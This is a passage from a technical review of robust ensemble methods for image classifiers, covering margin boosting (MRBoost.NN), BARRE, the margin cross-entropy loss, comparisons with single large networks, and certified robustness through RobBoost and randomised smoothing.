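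Even so, the new network's influence on the attack shrinks as the ensemble grows. In the fifth round it supplies only one of the five sets of logits, so the perturbations it trains on are mostly not aimed at it. Dbouk and Shanbhag reran MRBoost.NN from its public code and measured each member's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their ARC attack:

| Design | 1st network | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
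| ResNet-20 | 41.99% | 41.42% | 39.60% | 38.38% | 36.62% |
| MobileNetV1 | 46.22% | 44.52% | 42.03% | 39.36% | 33.40% |
| ResNet-18 | 48.72% | 47.56% | 45.72% | 43.38% | – |

Each new network is less robust to attacks than the one before. For the two ResNet designs, the last network's clean accuracy is about three points higher than the first's, as one would expect of networks trained against milder attacks. The lower robustness need not harm an averaged ensemble, whose members only have to compensate for one another's errors. It is a bigger problem when one network is drawn at random, because each network has to classify some inputs alone. When Dbouk and Shanbhag computed the best probabilities for drawing from the five MobileNetV1 networks, the fifth network's probability was zero.

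Step 4 is the main difference from greedy robust boosting. Because the loss depends only on the new network, a picture that the ensemble already classifies correctly by a wide margin can count as much as one it gets wrong. Step 2 gives no extra weight to difficult pictures either. The earlier networks influence the new one only through its starting point and the choice of perturbations, so the method keeps little of the reweighting that defines ordinary boosting. Zhang and colleagues also tried computing the loss for the whole ensemble, but robust accuracy after five rounds was slightly lower, at 54.00% compared with 54.42%.

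Starting each network from the previous one, which Zhang and colleagues call persistent initialisation, helped by a similar amount. With random starting weights, the ensemble reached 54.13%. Zhang and colleagues present persistent initialisation as an improvement that also helps the older method. They mistakenly write that Abernethy and colleagues studied only random initialisation, but the main text of the earlier paper describes starting from the previous model. The fair baseline is therefore greedy robust boosting with persistent initialisation. Zhang and colleagues' version of that method differs from the original in other ways, such as giving all the networks equal voting weights and training each one for 100 epochs.

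Attacking the whole ensemble makes later rounds slower. In round t, each batch needs ten passes through t networks for the attack and one pass through the new network for the update. Over five rounds this adds up to 155 passes, compared with 11 for a single network, so training the ensemble takes about 14 times as much computation. Training five networks jointly for 100 epochs would take 55 passes. Zhang and colleagues say the running time grows linearly with the number of networks, which fits the time per epoch but not the total over all rounds.

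### The margin cross-entropy loss

Ordinary cross-entropy has no separate term for any particular wrong class. Zhang and colleagues wanted a smooth loss that, like an entry in MRBoost's list, names one wrong label y′. Their margin cross-entropy (MCE) loss is:

MCE(g, y, y′) = CE(g, y) + CE(−g, y′)

where g is the list of logits. The first term is the usual loss. The second reverses the sign of every logit and then treats y′ as the right answer, so it is small when y′ has a low score.

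If classes 0, 1 and 2 have logits of 2, 1 and 0, and class 0 is correct, the ordinary cross-entropy is 0.41. Reversing the signs gives logits of −2, −1 and 0, so the second term of the loss is 1.41 against class 1 and 0.41 against class 2. Adding the two terms gives an MCE loss of 1.82 against class 1, the incorrect class with the higher logit, and 0.82 against class 2.

With only two classes, a low score for the wrong class is the same as a high score for the right one, so MCE is exactly twice the cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is known to lead to the largest margin for linear classifiers when a straight boundary separates two classes. Zhang and colleagues reply that this result may not extend to neural networks with many classes, so the new loss may still be needed there.

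MCE is an imperfect measure of the margin. In the example, raising the logit of class 2 from 0 to 1 leaves the correct class's lead over class 1 unchanged and halves its lead over class 2. This makes the classifier worse, yet the loss against class 1 falls from 1.82 to 1.41, because the second term shrinks when class 1's score drops relative to any other class, including the other wrong one.

In this example, averaging over all the wrong labels removes the problem. The averaged loss rises from 1.32 for the original logits to 1.41 after the change. The averaged second term is smallest when the wrong classes all have the same score and the correct class scores far above them.

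*Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) uses a different margin term, which penalises only the strongest wrong class:

boosted cross-entropy = −log(p of the correct class) − log(1 − p of the strongest wrong class)

For logits of 2, 1 and 0, the second part is 0.28 and the total is 0.69. The second part does not depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the weaker classes.

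### Choosing the wrong label

MRBoost.NN has to choose both a perturbation and a wrong label for each picture. The version closest to the theory would draw both at random, with probability proportional to

e^( η × MCE of the earlier networks' summed logits )

Even this is only an approximation. Exact MRBoost adds up the networks' separate mistakes, whereas the formula first adds their logits, so one very confident network can outweigh the others. Drawing from this distribution is also slow, because the space of perturbations has 3,072 dimensions. Zhang and colleagues replace it with a search for the worst perturbation, and tried three samplers that differ in how they treat the wrong label:

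- SAMPLER.RND picks a wrong label at random and finds the perturbation that raises the MCE loss against it.
- SAMPLER.MAX finds the wrong label and perturbation that together give the highest loss.
- SAMPLER.ALL finds one perturbation that raises the total loss over all the wrong labels, and trains on all of them.

They tested each sampler by training a single ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The last row is a control that doubles the ordinary loss, to check whether any gain came simply from a larger loss.

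| Method | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SAMPLER.ALL | 50.95% | 82.06% |
| SAMPLER.RND | 50.77% | 82.24% |
| SAMPLER.MAX | 44.54% | 68.86% |
| Adversarial training, doubled loss | 50.87% | 81.62% |

They kept SAMPLER.ALL because it had the highest robust accuracy and because one pass through the network gives the loss for every wrong label.

The first row of the ablation table is probably an error. The paper's main results list the same two figures, 82.06% and 50.95%, for plain adversarial training without MCE, and 81.13% and 51.86% for adversarial training with MCE and SAMPLER.ALL. If that row were right, the new loss would barely improve on doubling the ordinary loss, which gives 50.87%.

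The boosting experiments help to settle the matter, because the first network in each is a single adversarially trained network. Its robust accuracy was between 50.95% and 51.05% in four runs with ordinary cross-entropy, and between 51.68% and 51.92% in four runs with MCE. The main results are therefore much more likely to be correct, and SAMPLER.ALL's real lead over SAMPLER.RND is about one point.

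The evidence on SAMPLER.MAX is less clear. It scores more than six points below the other samplers in the ablation table, but Zhang and colleagues write in the conference version that it achieves good robustness and that its drawback is speed. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of classes, so it would take about ten times as long on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10.

The published pseudocode sums the second term over the pictures in a batch and their wrong labels, divides by the number of pictures times the number of classes, and then divides by the number of wrong labels. The formula in the paper doesn't divide by the number of classes, so code written this way would give the second term a tenth of its intended weight on CIFAR-10 and a hundredth on CIFAR-100. If the experiments used such code, they tested a loss with a much weaker second term than the formula describes.

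### What the loss adds to a single network

MCE can replace cross-entropy in ordinary adversarial training of a single network. Zhang and colleagues tried this with ResNet-18 on three datasets, including SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They measured robust accuracy under PGD-20 at the best point in training and at the end.

| Dataset | Best point, cross-entropy | Best point, MCE | End, cross-entropy | End, MCE |
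|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 52.09% | 53.25% | 42.76% | 46.78% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50.95% | 51.86% | 46.39% | 48.47% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.09% | 28.25% | 22.96% | 24.93% |

MCE raises robust accuracy by about one percentage point at the best checkpoint and two to four points at the end of training, so it reduces robust overfitting without removing it. Stopping early still helps more than changing the loss. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy at the best checkpoint fell by 0.9 points, which offsets the gain in robustness. MCE adds little training time, with one epoch on CIFAR-10 taking 72 seconds instead of 71.

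They then added MCE to five training methods on a larger network, WideResNet-34-10. The methods were plain adversarial training, TRADES, MART, GAIR and AWP. MART puts more weight on pictures the network is unsure of, GAIR reweights pictures in a different way, and AWP perturbs the network's weights as well as the pictures during training.

| Method | PGD-20, original | PGD-20, with MCE | AutoAttack, original | AutoAttack, with MCE |
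|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 54.12% | 55.40% | 50.13% | 52.07% |
| TRADES | 54.97% | 56.23% | 51.92% | 52.40% |
| MART | 55.75% | 56.31% | 50.85% | 52.81% |
| GAIR | 58.99% | 61.79% | 44.04% | 44.22% |
| AWP | 57.37% | 58.40% | 53.67% | 54.69% |

The results for plain adversarial training and AWP are the most convincing, because both gain one to two points under AutoAttack when only the loss is changed.

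With GAIR, MCE appears to add 2.8 points under PGD-20 but adds only 0.2 under AutoAttack, so the AutoAttack columns matter. GAIR's scores under the two attacks differ by more than 17 points, which suggests that GAIR masks gradients.

The gain for TRADES is doubtful for a different reason. MCE brought no benefit under the most successful attack, Carlini–Wagner, which left TRADES with 49.51% accuracy without MCE and 49.49% with it. Both results are lower than either AutoAttack figure.

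Zhang and colleagues changed both the main loss and the penalty in TRADES and MART. Both methods penalise differences between the network's outputs on the unaltered and perturbed pictures, and the MCE versions add a second penalty computed from the reversed logits. This stronger penalty could account for part of any improvement.

They also checked whether MCE merely makes the usual attack less effective, by running PGD-20 with MCE in place of cross-entropy. They report that accuracy changed from 50.95% to 51.19%, but 50.95% is again the figure for plain adversarial training. If the network started at 51.86%, the adapted attack lowered its accuracy by 0.7 points, too little to suggest serious masking. The AutoAttack results are better evidence, because that suite includes an attack that uses no gradients.

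Dbouk and Shanbhag later used MCE to train all their networks, including the baselines. This shows that other researchers found the loss practical, but it does not test whether MCE is better than cross-entropy. Spratling (2025), in *A margin-based replacement for cross-entropy loss*, proposes another margin-based loss, HEM, as a general replacement for cross-entropy and reports that it often beats losses designed for particular tasks. This gives some support to margin-based losses in general, but the evidence for MCE itself still comes mainly from Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

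## Do margin-boosted ensembles beat a single large network?

In the main test, a margin-boosted ensemble beat a single network of about the same size by two percentage points. But the ensemble also used a better training loss, and a different single network in the same paper scored higher than the ensemble. There is stronger evidence for the narrower claim that boosting several networks gives more robustness than training one network of the same design.

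Whether a comparison is fair depends on which resource the defender is short of. Two classifiers with the same number of parameters can differ in how much computation they need for training and for classifying one picture. The figures below count each multiplication and each addition as one operation, so a ResNet-18 needs 1.1 billion operations to classify a CIFAR-10 picture. All accuracies are for CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit unless stated otherwise.

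### Two networks trained as one

The clearest evidence that an ensemble can beat a single large network comes from an experiment without boosting. In *Strength in Numbers*, Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) asked how a defender should use extra computing power. They compared three ways of roughly doubling the computation of a WideResNet-28-10: one network 1.5 times as wide, two networks trained separately, and two networks trained jointly. Each pair averaged its networks' probabilities.

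In joint training, the attack targets the pair's averaged output, and each update changes both networks to lower the loss of that average. The loss gives equal weight to unaltered and attacked pictures.

They then attacked each classifier with two 500-step versions of PGD. One takes the usual steps based on the sign of the gradient, and the other uses Adam, which adapts the step size for each pixel.

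| Classifier | Clean accuracy | PGD, sign steps | PGD, Adam steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 84% | 46% | 44% |
| One wider network | 85% | 47% | 47% |
| Two networks, trained separately | not reported | 49% | 47% |
| Two networks, trained jointly | 87% | 55% | 52% |

The number of parameters grows with the square of the width, so the wider network has about 2.25 times as many as the original and is about an eighth larger than the pair. The jointly trained pair still beats it by at least five points. Two separately trained networks do little or no better than the wider one, so most of the pair's advantage comes from joint training.

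Grefenstette and colleagues chose which snapshot of each classifier to attack by its accuracy on the test images, which slightly inflates all the scores. This doesn't explain the pair's lead, because the pair also led when the snapshots from the end of training were attacked. Under a 20-step attack, its accuracy was 52% and the wider network's was 44%.

Gradient masking may explain some of the lead, because very confident networks give an attack on averaged probabilities little gradient to follow. An appendix to the paper reports an attack on the members' logits instead, with the number of steps doubled until accuracy stopped falling. Under this attack, an ensemble of four jointly trained networks had 49.7% accuracy, compared with 52% under the 20-step attack. The paper doesn't report the same attack on the pair or the wider network, so the true lead could be smaller than five points.

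The appendix also gives the accuracy of the four networks on their own:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.8% | 34.4% |
| 2 | 79.1% | 43.9% |
| 3 | 69.1% | 38.7% |
| 4 | 49.0% | 23.7% |
| All four together | 87.6% | 49.7% |

The fourth network misclassifies half of unaltered pictures. Joint training optimizes only the group's average, so no member has to be a good classifier by itself. The ensemble is closer to one large network with four branches than to a group of individually good classifiers. The result suggests that splitting a wide network into branches can help, but it isn't evidence for training the members one at a time.

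### Five small networks against one deep network

Abernethy and colleagues trained their networks one at a time with greedy robust boosting. They compared five ResNet-20s and five ResNet-32s with a single ResNet-110 trained with standard adversarial training. They used the PGD-20 attack from ten random starting points and averaged the figures over ten runs.

| Perturbation limit | One ResNet-110 | Five ResNet-20s | Five ResNet-32s |
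|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 69.0% | 69.2% | 70.1% |
| 4/255 | 63.4% | 62.7% | 64.6% |
| 8/255 | 46.0% | 45.6% | 47.4% |
| 16/255 | 28.9% | 27.4% | 29.7% |

The number in each name is the number of layers, and the layers have the same widths in the standard versions of these networks. Five ResNet-20s have 100 layers in total, slightly fewer than the ResNet-110, and they lose at every limit except the smallest. Five ResNet-32s have 160 layers and win at every limit. Abernethy and colleagues describe this ensemble as a bit larger than the ResNet-110. It has about a third more parameters (2.3 million compared with 1.7 million), which could account for a lead of 1.4 points.

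The paper's ImageNet test has the same problem. Five ResNet-32s kept 14% accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255 and a single ResNet-50 kept 11%, but the paper acknowledges that the ensemble was significantly larger.

Abernethy and colleagues' better argument is about training time. For any given training time, the ensemble reached higher robust accuracy than the single network. Attacking small networks takes little compute, and the method stores the earlier networks' scores instead of recomputing them. However, the single network was trained with ordinary adversarial training, and they note that other researchers had also found ways to speed that up.

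### Five boosted networks against a ResNet-152

Zhang and colleagues matched the number of parameters more closely, with 55.9 million across their five ResNet-18s and 58.2 million in the single ResNet-152. They also trained five ResNet-18s as one model and ran their own version of greedy robust boosting. All the robust accuracies are measured against the PGD-20 attack.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
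|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-152 | 82.67% | 52.32% |
| Five ResNet-18s, trained jointly | 82.61% | 51.73% |
| Five ResNet-18s, greedy robust boosting | 82.78% | 53.28% |
| MRBoost.NN after one round | 81.34% | 51.92% |
| After two rounds | 84.97% | 52.97% |
| After three rounds | 85.28% | 53.62% |
| After four rounds | 85.99% | 54.26% |
| After five rounds | 86.16% | 54.42% |

The finished ensemble beats the ResNet-152 by 2.1 percentage points in robust accuracy and 3.5 points in clean accuracy. With 10,000 test images, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 1.4 points, so the lead is probably real, but this doesn't establish what caused it.

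One possible explanation for the difference is training time, because the boosted networks were trained for 500 epochs in total and the ResNet-152 for 100. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work to argue that longer training doesn't help a single network, which is consistent with robust overfitting.

Counting epochs also exaggerates the difference in computation. One pass through a ResNet-152 takes about 6.7 times as many operations as one through a ResNet-18. The five rounds of boosting, including the attacks on all the earlier networks, took only about twice as much computation as training the ResNet-152. The ensemble was already ahead after two rounds, with less than half of the ResNet-152's training computation, so more training is not the main explanation for its advantage.

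The difference in loss functions matters more. MRBoost.NN used the margin cross-entropy (MCE) loss, while the ResNet-152 and the five jointly trained networks used ordinary cross-entropy. MCE alone had raised the robust accuracy of single networks by about one percentage point.

An appendix helps estimate how much of the lead in robustness came from MCE. It includes a boosted ensemble that uses ordinary cross-entropy and, like MRBoost.NN, computes the loss for the new network alone. After five rounds this ensemble reached 85.81% clean and 52.52% robust accuracy, only 0.2 points more robust than the ResNet-152. The best cross-entropy ensemble, shown in the table, reached 53.28% robust accuracy and leads by one point. Without MCE, then, between half and nine tenths of the lead disappears. The gain in clean accuracy depends less on MCE, since the ensemble with 52.52% robust accuracy still beats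 the ResNet-152 by 3.1 points on unaltered pictures.

Zhang and colleagues do not report a ResNet-152 trained with MCE, which would be the natural control.

### A better single network

A single network of about the same size can also be more robust than a ResNet-152. In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues trained a WideResNet-34-10 to test MCE, and it had higher robust accuracy than the ensemble.

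| Classifier | Parameters | Operations per picture | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five boosted ResNet-18s, MCE | 56 million | 5.6 billion | 86.16% | 54.42% |
| WideResNet-34-10, cross-entropy | 46 million | 13.3 billion | 86.31% | 54.12% |
| WideResNet-34-10, MCE | 46 million | 13.3 billion | 85.56% | 55.40% |

With the same loss, the single network, a WideResNet, is one point more robust and 0.6 points less accurate on unaltered pictures. It took about 15% less computation to train and has fewer parameters, so a defender with limited memory would choose it. But it needs 2.4 times as many operations to classify a picture, so a defender who has to classify many pictures with little computation would choose the ensemble.

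These comparisons use only PGD-20, because Zhang and colleagues report no AutoAttack results for their ensembles. Under AutoAttack, which is stronger, the ensemble's two-point lead could grow, shrink or reverse. Their single-network results show how easily a lead of this size can change. The training method MART beat TRADES by 0.8 points under PGD-20 but lost by 1.1 under AutoAttack. Switching from PGD-20 to AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 3.1 to 4.9 points, depending on the method, except for GAIR, whose accuracy fell by 15 points or more.

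### Why did joint training gain so little?

The most puzzling result in Zhang and colleagues' experiment is how little the five jointly trained networks gained over a single one. They reached 51.73%, while one ResNet-18 trained with the same loss reached 50.95%. Making the network five times larger thus added 0.8 points, whereas doubling it had added eight in 2018. Zhang and colleagues call for research into why boosting outperforms large networks trained end to end, but they don't discuss the conflict with the earlier result.

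Several differences between the experiments might explain their different results. Grefenstette and colleagues trained for 500,000 updates on batches of 128 pictures, or 1,280 epochs, compared with 100 epochs in the later study. They also used much wider networks, averaged probabilities instead of logits, and included unaltered pictures in the loss. Averaging also divides the gradient that reaches each network by the number of networks. If Zhang and colleagues kept the learning rate for a single network, their five networks may have learned too slowly. Nobody has tested these explanations against one another.

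The jointly trained baseline may be undertrained. To match the boosted ensemble, it would need to gain 3.5 points over a single ResNet-18, less than half of what joint training gained in 2018.

Another missing control is an average of five ResNet-18s trained separately with MCE. This would take about a third as much compute to train as MRBoost.NN and would show how much of the gain comes from averaging alone. In 2018, the separately trained pair beat a single network by three points.

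### Matching the inference cost

Dbouk and Shanbhag object that MRBoost has to run every member on every picture, which multiplies the computation needed for inference by four or five. They argue that a larger adversarially trained network can match its robustness with the same number of operations. They consider the best boosting methods "obsolete" for anyone who needs a classifier to be both robust and efficient.

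They make this case with a chart of robust accuracy against inference cost. Their tables also contain two comparisons at nearly equal inference cost. Both use the ARC attack, and every network in them was trained with MCE, so the loss gives neither side an advantage.

| Classifier | Operations per picture | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One MobileNetV1 | 0.31 billion | 79.01% | 46.22% | 23.45% |
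| Four boosted ResNet-20s | 0.32 billion | 76.96% | 46.34% | 21.36% |
| One ResNet-18 | 1.1 billion | 80.96% | 48.72% | 24.15% |
| Three boosted MobileNetV1s | 0.94 billion | 79.79% | 49.39% | 26.63% |

A single larger network can match an MRBoost ensemble in some cases but not all. The single MobileNetV1 is as robust as the four ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10, two points more robust on CIFAR-100, and more accurate on unaltered images. However, an ensemble of three MobileNetV1s beats the single ResNet-18 by 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.5 points on CIFAR-100, with slightly fewer operations.

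The design of the networks affects these results as much as the number of networks. MobileNetV1 uses a kind of convolution that needs few operations relative to its number of parameters, so one MobileNetV1 has about three times as many parameters as four ResNet-20s combined.

The operation count is also an imperfect guide to speed. Abernethy and colleagues point out that the members of an ensemble can run in parallel on separate processors. Most layers of a ResNet-152 have to run one after another, so the ensemble may finish sooner even when it uses as much energy.

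Dbouk and Shanbhag's experiments also serve as an independent check on MRBoost, because they trained their ensembles with its public code.

| Design | One network | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 41.99% | 44.68% | 46.09% | 46.34% |
| MobileNetV1 | 46.22% | 48.58% | 49.39% | 49.36% |
| ResNet-18 | 48.72% | 50.72% | 52.15% | 52.15% |

Boosting adds three to four points to each design, slightly more than the 2.5 points that Zhang and colleagues gained from their first round to their fifth. Nearly all the gain comes from the second and third networks. For ResNet-18, clean accuracy is also identical with three and four networks, so either the fourth network contributed nothing or the table repeats a column.

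### BARRE

Dbouk and Shanbhag's alternative avoids the higher inference cost by drawing one member at random for each picture. BARRE, short for boosting algorithm for robust randomised ensembles, trains the members for this purpose:

1. Adversarially train one network.
2. Copy its weights into a new network, and give every network so far the same probability of being drawn.
3. Attack the random draw, with the new network included, and train only the new network on the attacked pictures.
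4. Every ten epochs, recalculate the best probabilities.
5. After 100 epochs, freeze the new network and return to step 2, copying from the latest network.

The attack in step 3 follows the average of the members' output probabilities, weighted by their chances of being drawn, whereas MRBoost.NN attacks their summed logits. With two or three networks, step 4 only has to compare a short list of candidates. With more, it repeats this update:

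new probabilities = Π( old probabilities − (a / t) × g )

Here g lists the share of training pictures on which the attack fools each network, a is the step size, t counts the repetitions, and Π finds the nearest set of non-negative probabilities that add up to 1.

Suppose four networks each have a probability of 25%, the attack fools them on 50%, 52%, 54% and 60% of pictures, and a/t is 0.5. The new probabilities are 27%, 26%, 25% and 22%. The attack must then be rerun because the best perturbations depend on the probabilities.

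ARC is the strongest of the attacks they tried, but a pair of networks trained with it was much more robust on the training pictures and much less robust on new ones. They therefore trained with the weaker attack and used ARC only for testing.

The table compares BARRE with random draws from other groups of networks. The groups have five members for ResNet-20 and MobileNetV1 and four for ResNet-18. All entries in a column require the same amount of compute for inference.

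| Method | ResNet-20 | MobileNetV1 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adversarially trained network | 41.99% | 46.22% | 48.72% |
| Draw from separately trained networks | 45.77% | 49.57% | 51.43% |
| Draw from MRBoost's networks | 46.66% | 48.91% | 51.82% |
| Draw from BARRE's networks | 47.35% | 49.91% | 52.13% |

BARRE beats a single network by 3.4 to 5.4 points without using more operations per picture. But a group of separately trained networks already provides most of that gain, and BARRE adds only 0.3 to 1.6 points. BARRE also has higher clean accuracy than the group (83.54% compared with 80.99% for ResNet-18).

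With four networks, BARRE is also within 0.1 points of MRBoost's averaged ensemble for all three designs and uses a quarter of the operations. The averaged ensemble is 0.6 to 1.5 points more accurate on unaltered pictures.

The measurements are not precise enough to support such close ties. ARC originally attacked the members in a fixed order, and randomising the order lowered BARRE's accuracy with four ResNet-18s from 53.62% to 52.13%. Another improvement to the attack could easily reveal a gap in accuracy between BARRE and MRBoost. BARRE does not reduce storage, because all the networks have to be ready for use, and training them still takes several times as long as training one.

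### Results and costs side by side

The table lists the main comparisons, with the number of parameters, operations and training epochs for each model. Where a paper doesn't report the number of parameters or operations, the table gives an estimate for the standard version of the design. Epochs are totals over all rounds of boosting.

| Year | Classifier | Parameters (millions) | Epochs | Operations per picture (billions) | Attack | Robust accuracy |
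|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | One wider WideResNet-28 | 82 | 1,280 | 24 | PGD, 500 Adam steps | 47% |
| 2018 | Two WideResNet-28-10s, separate | 73 | 1,280 each | 21 | PGD, 500 Adam steps | 47% |
| 2018 | Two WideResNet-28-10s, joint | 73 | 1,280 | 21 | PGD, 500 Adam steps | 52% |
| 2021 | One ResNet-110 | 1.7 | longer in hours than the ensembles | 0.5 | PGD-20, 10 starts | 46.0% |
| 2021 | Five boosted ResNet-20s | 1.4 | 310 | 0.4 | PGD-20, 10 starts | 45.6% |
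| 2021 | Five boosted ResNet-32s | 2.3 | 310 | 0.7 | PGD-20, 10 starts | 47.4% |
| 2022 | One ResNet-152 | 58 | 100 | 7.4 | PGD-20 | 52.32% |
| 2022 | Five ResNet-18s, joint | 56 | 100 | 5.6 | PGD-20 | 51.73% |
| 2022 | Two boosted ResNet-18s, MCE | 22 | 200 | 2.2 | PGD-20 | 52.97% |
| 2022 | Five boosted ResNet-18s, MCE | 56 | 500 | 5.6 | PGD-20 | 54.42% |
| 2022 | One WideResNet-34-10, MCE | 46 | 100 | 13.3 | PGD-20 | 55.40% |
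| 2023 | One MobileNetV1, MCE | 3.2 | 100 | 0.3 | ARC | 46.22% |
| 2023 | Four boosted ResNet-20s, MCE | 1.1 | 400 | 0.3 | ARC | 46.34% |
| 2023 | One ResNet-18, MCE | 11 | 100 | 1.1 | ARC | 48.72% |
| 2023 | Three boosted MobileNetV1s, MCE | 10 | 300 | 0.9 | ARC | 49.39% |
| 2023 | Four ResNet-18s, MRBoost | 45 | 400 | 4.4 | ARC | 52.15% |
| 2023 | Four ResNet-18s, BARRE | 45 | 400 | 1.1 | ARC | 52.13% |

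Rows from different years are not directly comparable because the training recipes and attacks differ. A single ResNet-18 trained with MCE scored 51.92% in 2022 and 48.72% in 2023. That difference is larger than the gap between the boosted ensemble and the ResNet-152.

### Later verdicts and stronger networks

*LOTOS* is less favourable to margin boosting, saying that the method of Zhang and colleagues did no better than the earlier diversity methods DVERGE and TRS. It makes this claim in one sentence of a survey of related work and gives no figures. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), who is also the first author of *LOTOS*, repeats the claim almost word for word in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, so the second paper is not independent support. The claim carries much less weight than Dbouk and Shanbhag's rerun.

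*LOTOS* gives a reason to doubt that boosting would help the strongest networks as much as it helps weaker ones. Its experiments capped how strongly each layer in three ResNet-18s could respond to a change in its input, which lowers the Lipschitz constant. Each network became more robust, but adversarial examples made for one also fooled the others more often.

The paper supports this with a bound. If neither network's loss can change faster than L, and an attacker moves the input by at most ε, then for adversarial examples made against network A:

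difference between the losses of A and B ≤ 2Lε + difference on unaltered inputs

A smaller L therefore forces the two networks' losses closer together. This alone is weak evidence that the networks share weaknesses, because a small L also limits how much the attack can raise either loss. The measured increase in transfer is better evidence. If adversarial training has a similar effect, an ensemble gains less as its members become more robust.

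The boosted ensembles above correctly classify between 45% and 55% of images under attack. The best single networks now correctly classify more than 70% under the harder AutoAttack, largely because they train on more data. Boosting five networks of that size with MRBoost.NN would take about 14 times as much computation as training one. According to the scaling formula of Bartoldson and colleagues, the same computation could instead train a single network more than three times as large on more than three times as many images.

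## Can an ensemble's robustness be proved?

Researchers can prove that an ensemble is robust on some images. On CIFAR-10, with the usual limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel, they have proved it for about a quarter of the test images. That is roughly half the share that boosted ensembles still classify correctly under attack.

A stronger attack may show that an ensemble is less robust than earlier tests suggested, as happened with ADP. A proof of robustness, or certificate, also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) pointed out that the designers of diverse ensembles had tested them only with existing attacks and had not certified any of them.

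Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that a classifier labels correctly and for which there is a proof that no allowed perturbation changes the label. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of methods for getting such proofs. Exact methods determine whether a successful perturbation exists, but at the time nobody had scaled them beyond networks with about 100,000 internal values. Conservative methods either prove that a picture is safe or reach no conclusion, sometimes even when the picture is safe.

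Many of these proofs use the margin between the correct class's score and each wrong class's score. PGD may miss the perturbation that makes this margin smallest, so a proof needs a guaranteed lower bound on the margin.

### Certified RobBoost

In *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble*, Zhang, Cheng and Hsieh (2019) choose the members' voting weights to raise such a lower bound. They call the method RobBoost. The 2022 margin-boosting paper, whose first author is a different Zhang, uses the same name for a different algorithm, the greedy robust boosting of Abernethy and colleagues.

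Their starting point is a verification program that bounds each network's margin from below by a straight-line function of the pixel changes. The function has a constant c and one slope per pixel. An l-infinity attacker does the most damage by moving every pixel by ε against its slope, so

margin ≥ c − ε × (sum of the slopes' absolute values)

An ensemble that averages scores also averages the constants and the slopes, and it does so before taking absolute values. Slopes with opposite signs therefore cancel. In this example there are two pixels and ε is 0.1:

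| Classifier | c | Slopes | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 8 and 4 | −0.2 |
| B | 1 | 8 and −4 | −0.2 |
| Average of A and B | 1 | 8 and 0 | 0.2 |

Neither network has a certificate for this picture, but their average does.

So that no network counts for more merely because its scores are larger, RobBoost first rescales the networks to have the same average c. It then looks for the weights that minimise

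sum over pictures and wrong labels of max(1 − lower bound, 0)

It adjusts one weight at a time and rescales the others so that they add up to 1. Two or three passes over the weights are enough. MRBoost maximises the smallest margin, whereas this loss adds up the shortfalls, so one picture that the ensemble cannot get right does not determine the result.

An ensemble can help even where every network's bound is negative, as the example above shows. Zhang, Cheng and Hsieh mistakenly believe that it can't, so they discard such data before choosing the weights. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this removed 14% of the data, including any cases where only cancellation between networks could have produced a certificate.

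They applied RobBoost to 12 small networks for MNIST and 11 for CIFAR-10, all trained with a method that makes networks easier to certify.

| Data and limit | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy | Certified accuracy with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.6% | 98.8% | 95.5% | 95.4% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 98.0% | 96.9% | 87.4% | 86.3% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 90.2% | 80.5% | 63.4% | 61.4% |
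| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 65.2% | 58.2% | 50.5% | 48.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 39.1% | 30.9% | 25.7% | 25.5% |

Choosing the weights adds at most about two points over equal weights. The clean and PGD figures are rough, since they are all multiples of 1/256, which suggests a sample of only 256 images.

The ensemble compares more favourably with a single network. The best single network from the same training method had 21.8% certified and 28.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The ensemble scores higher on both measures and takes up 5.6 megabytes instead of 40.

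Zhang, Cheng and Hsieh also used actual boosting, training five networks one after another to raise the ensemble's lower bound. Certified accuracy rose from 60.2% to 65.4% on MNIST for perturbations of up to 0.3, and from 48.8% to 50.5% on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of up to 2/255. Most of the gain came from the first two or three networks, as it did with MRBoost.

### Randomised smoothing

Straight-line bounds become too loose for large networks. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem because it uses only the network's outputs. It makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to each, and returns the label the network gives most often. The noise added to each pixel value is Gaussian (bell-shaped), with standard deviation σ.

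Let p be the share of noisy copies that get the most common label and q the share that get the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed label cannot change under any perturbation with an l2 length below

R = (σ/2) × ( Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q) )

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the network labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat" and 5% "dog". Then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.64) = 0.73. Testers usually estimate only p and assume that all the other copies get the same rival label. The radius is then σ × Φ⁻¹(p), or 0.64.

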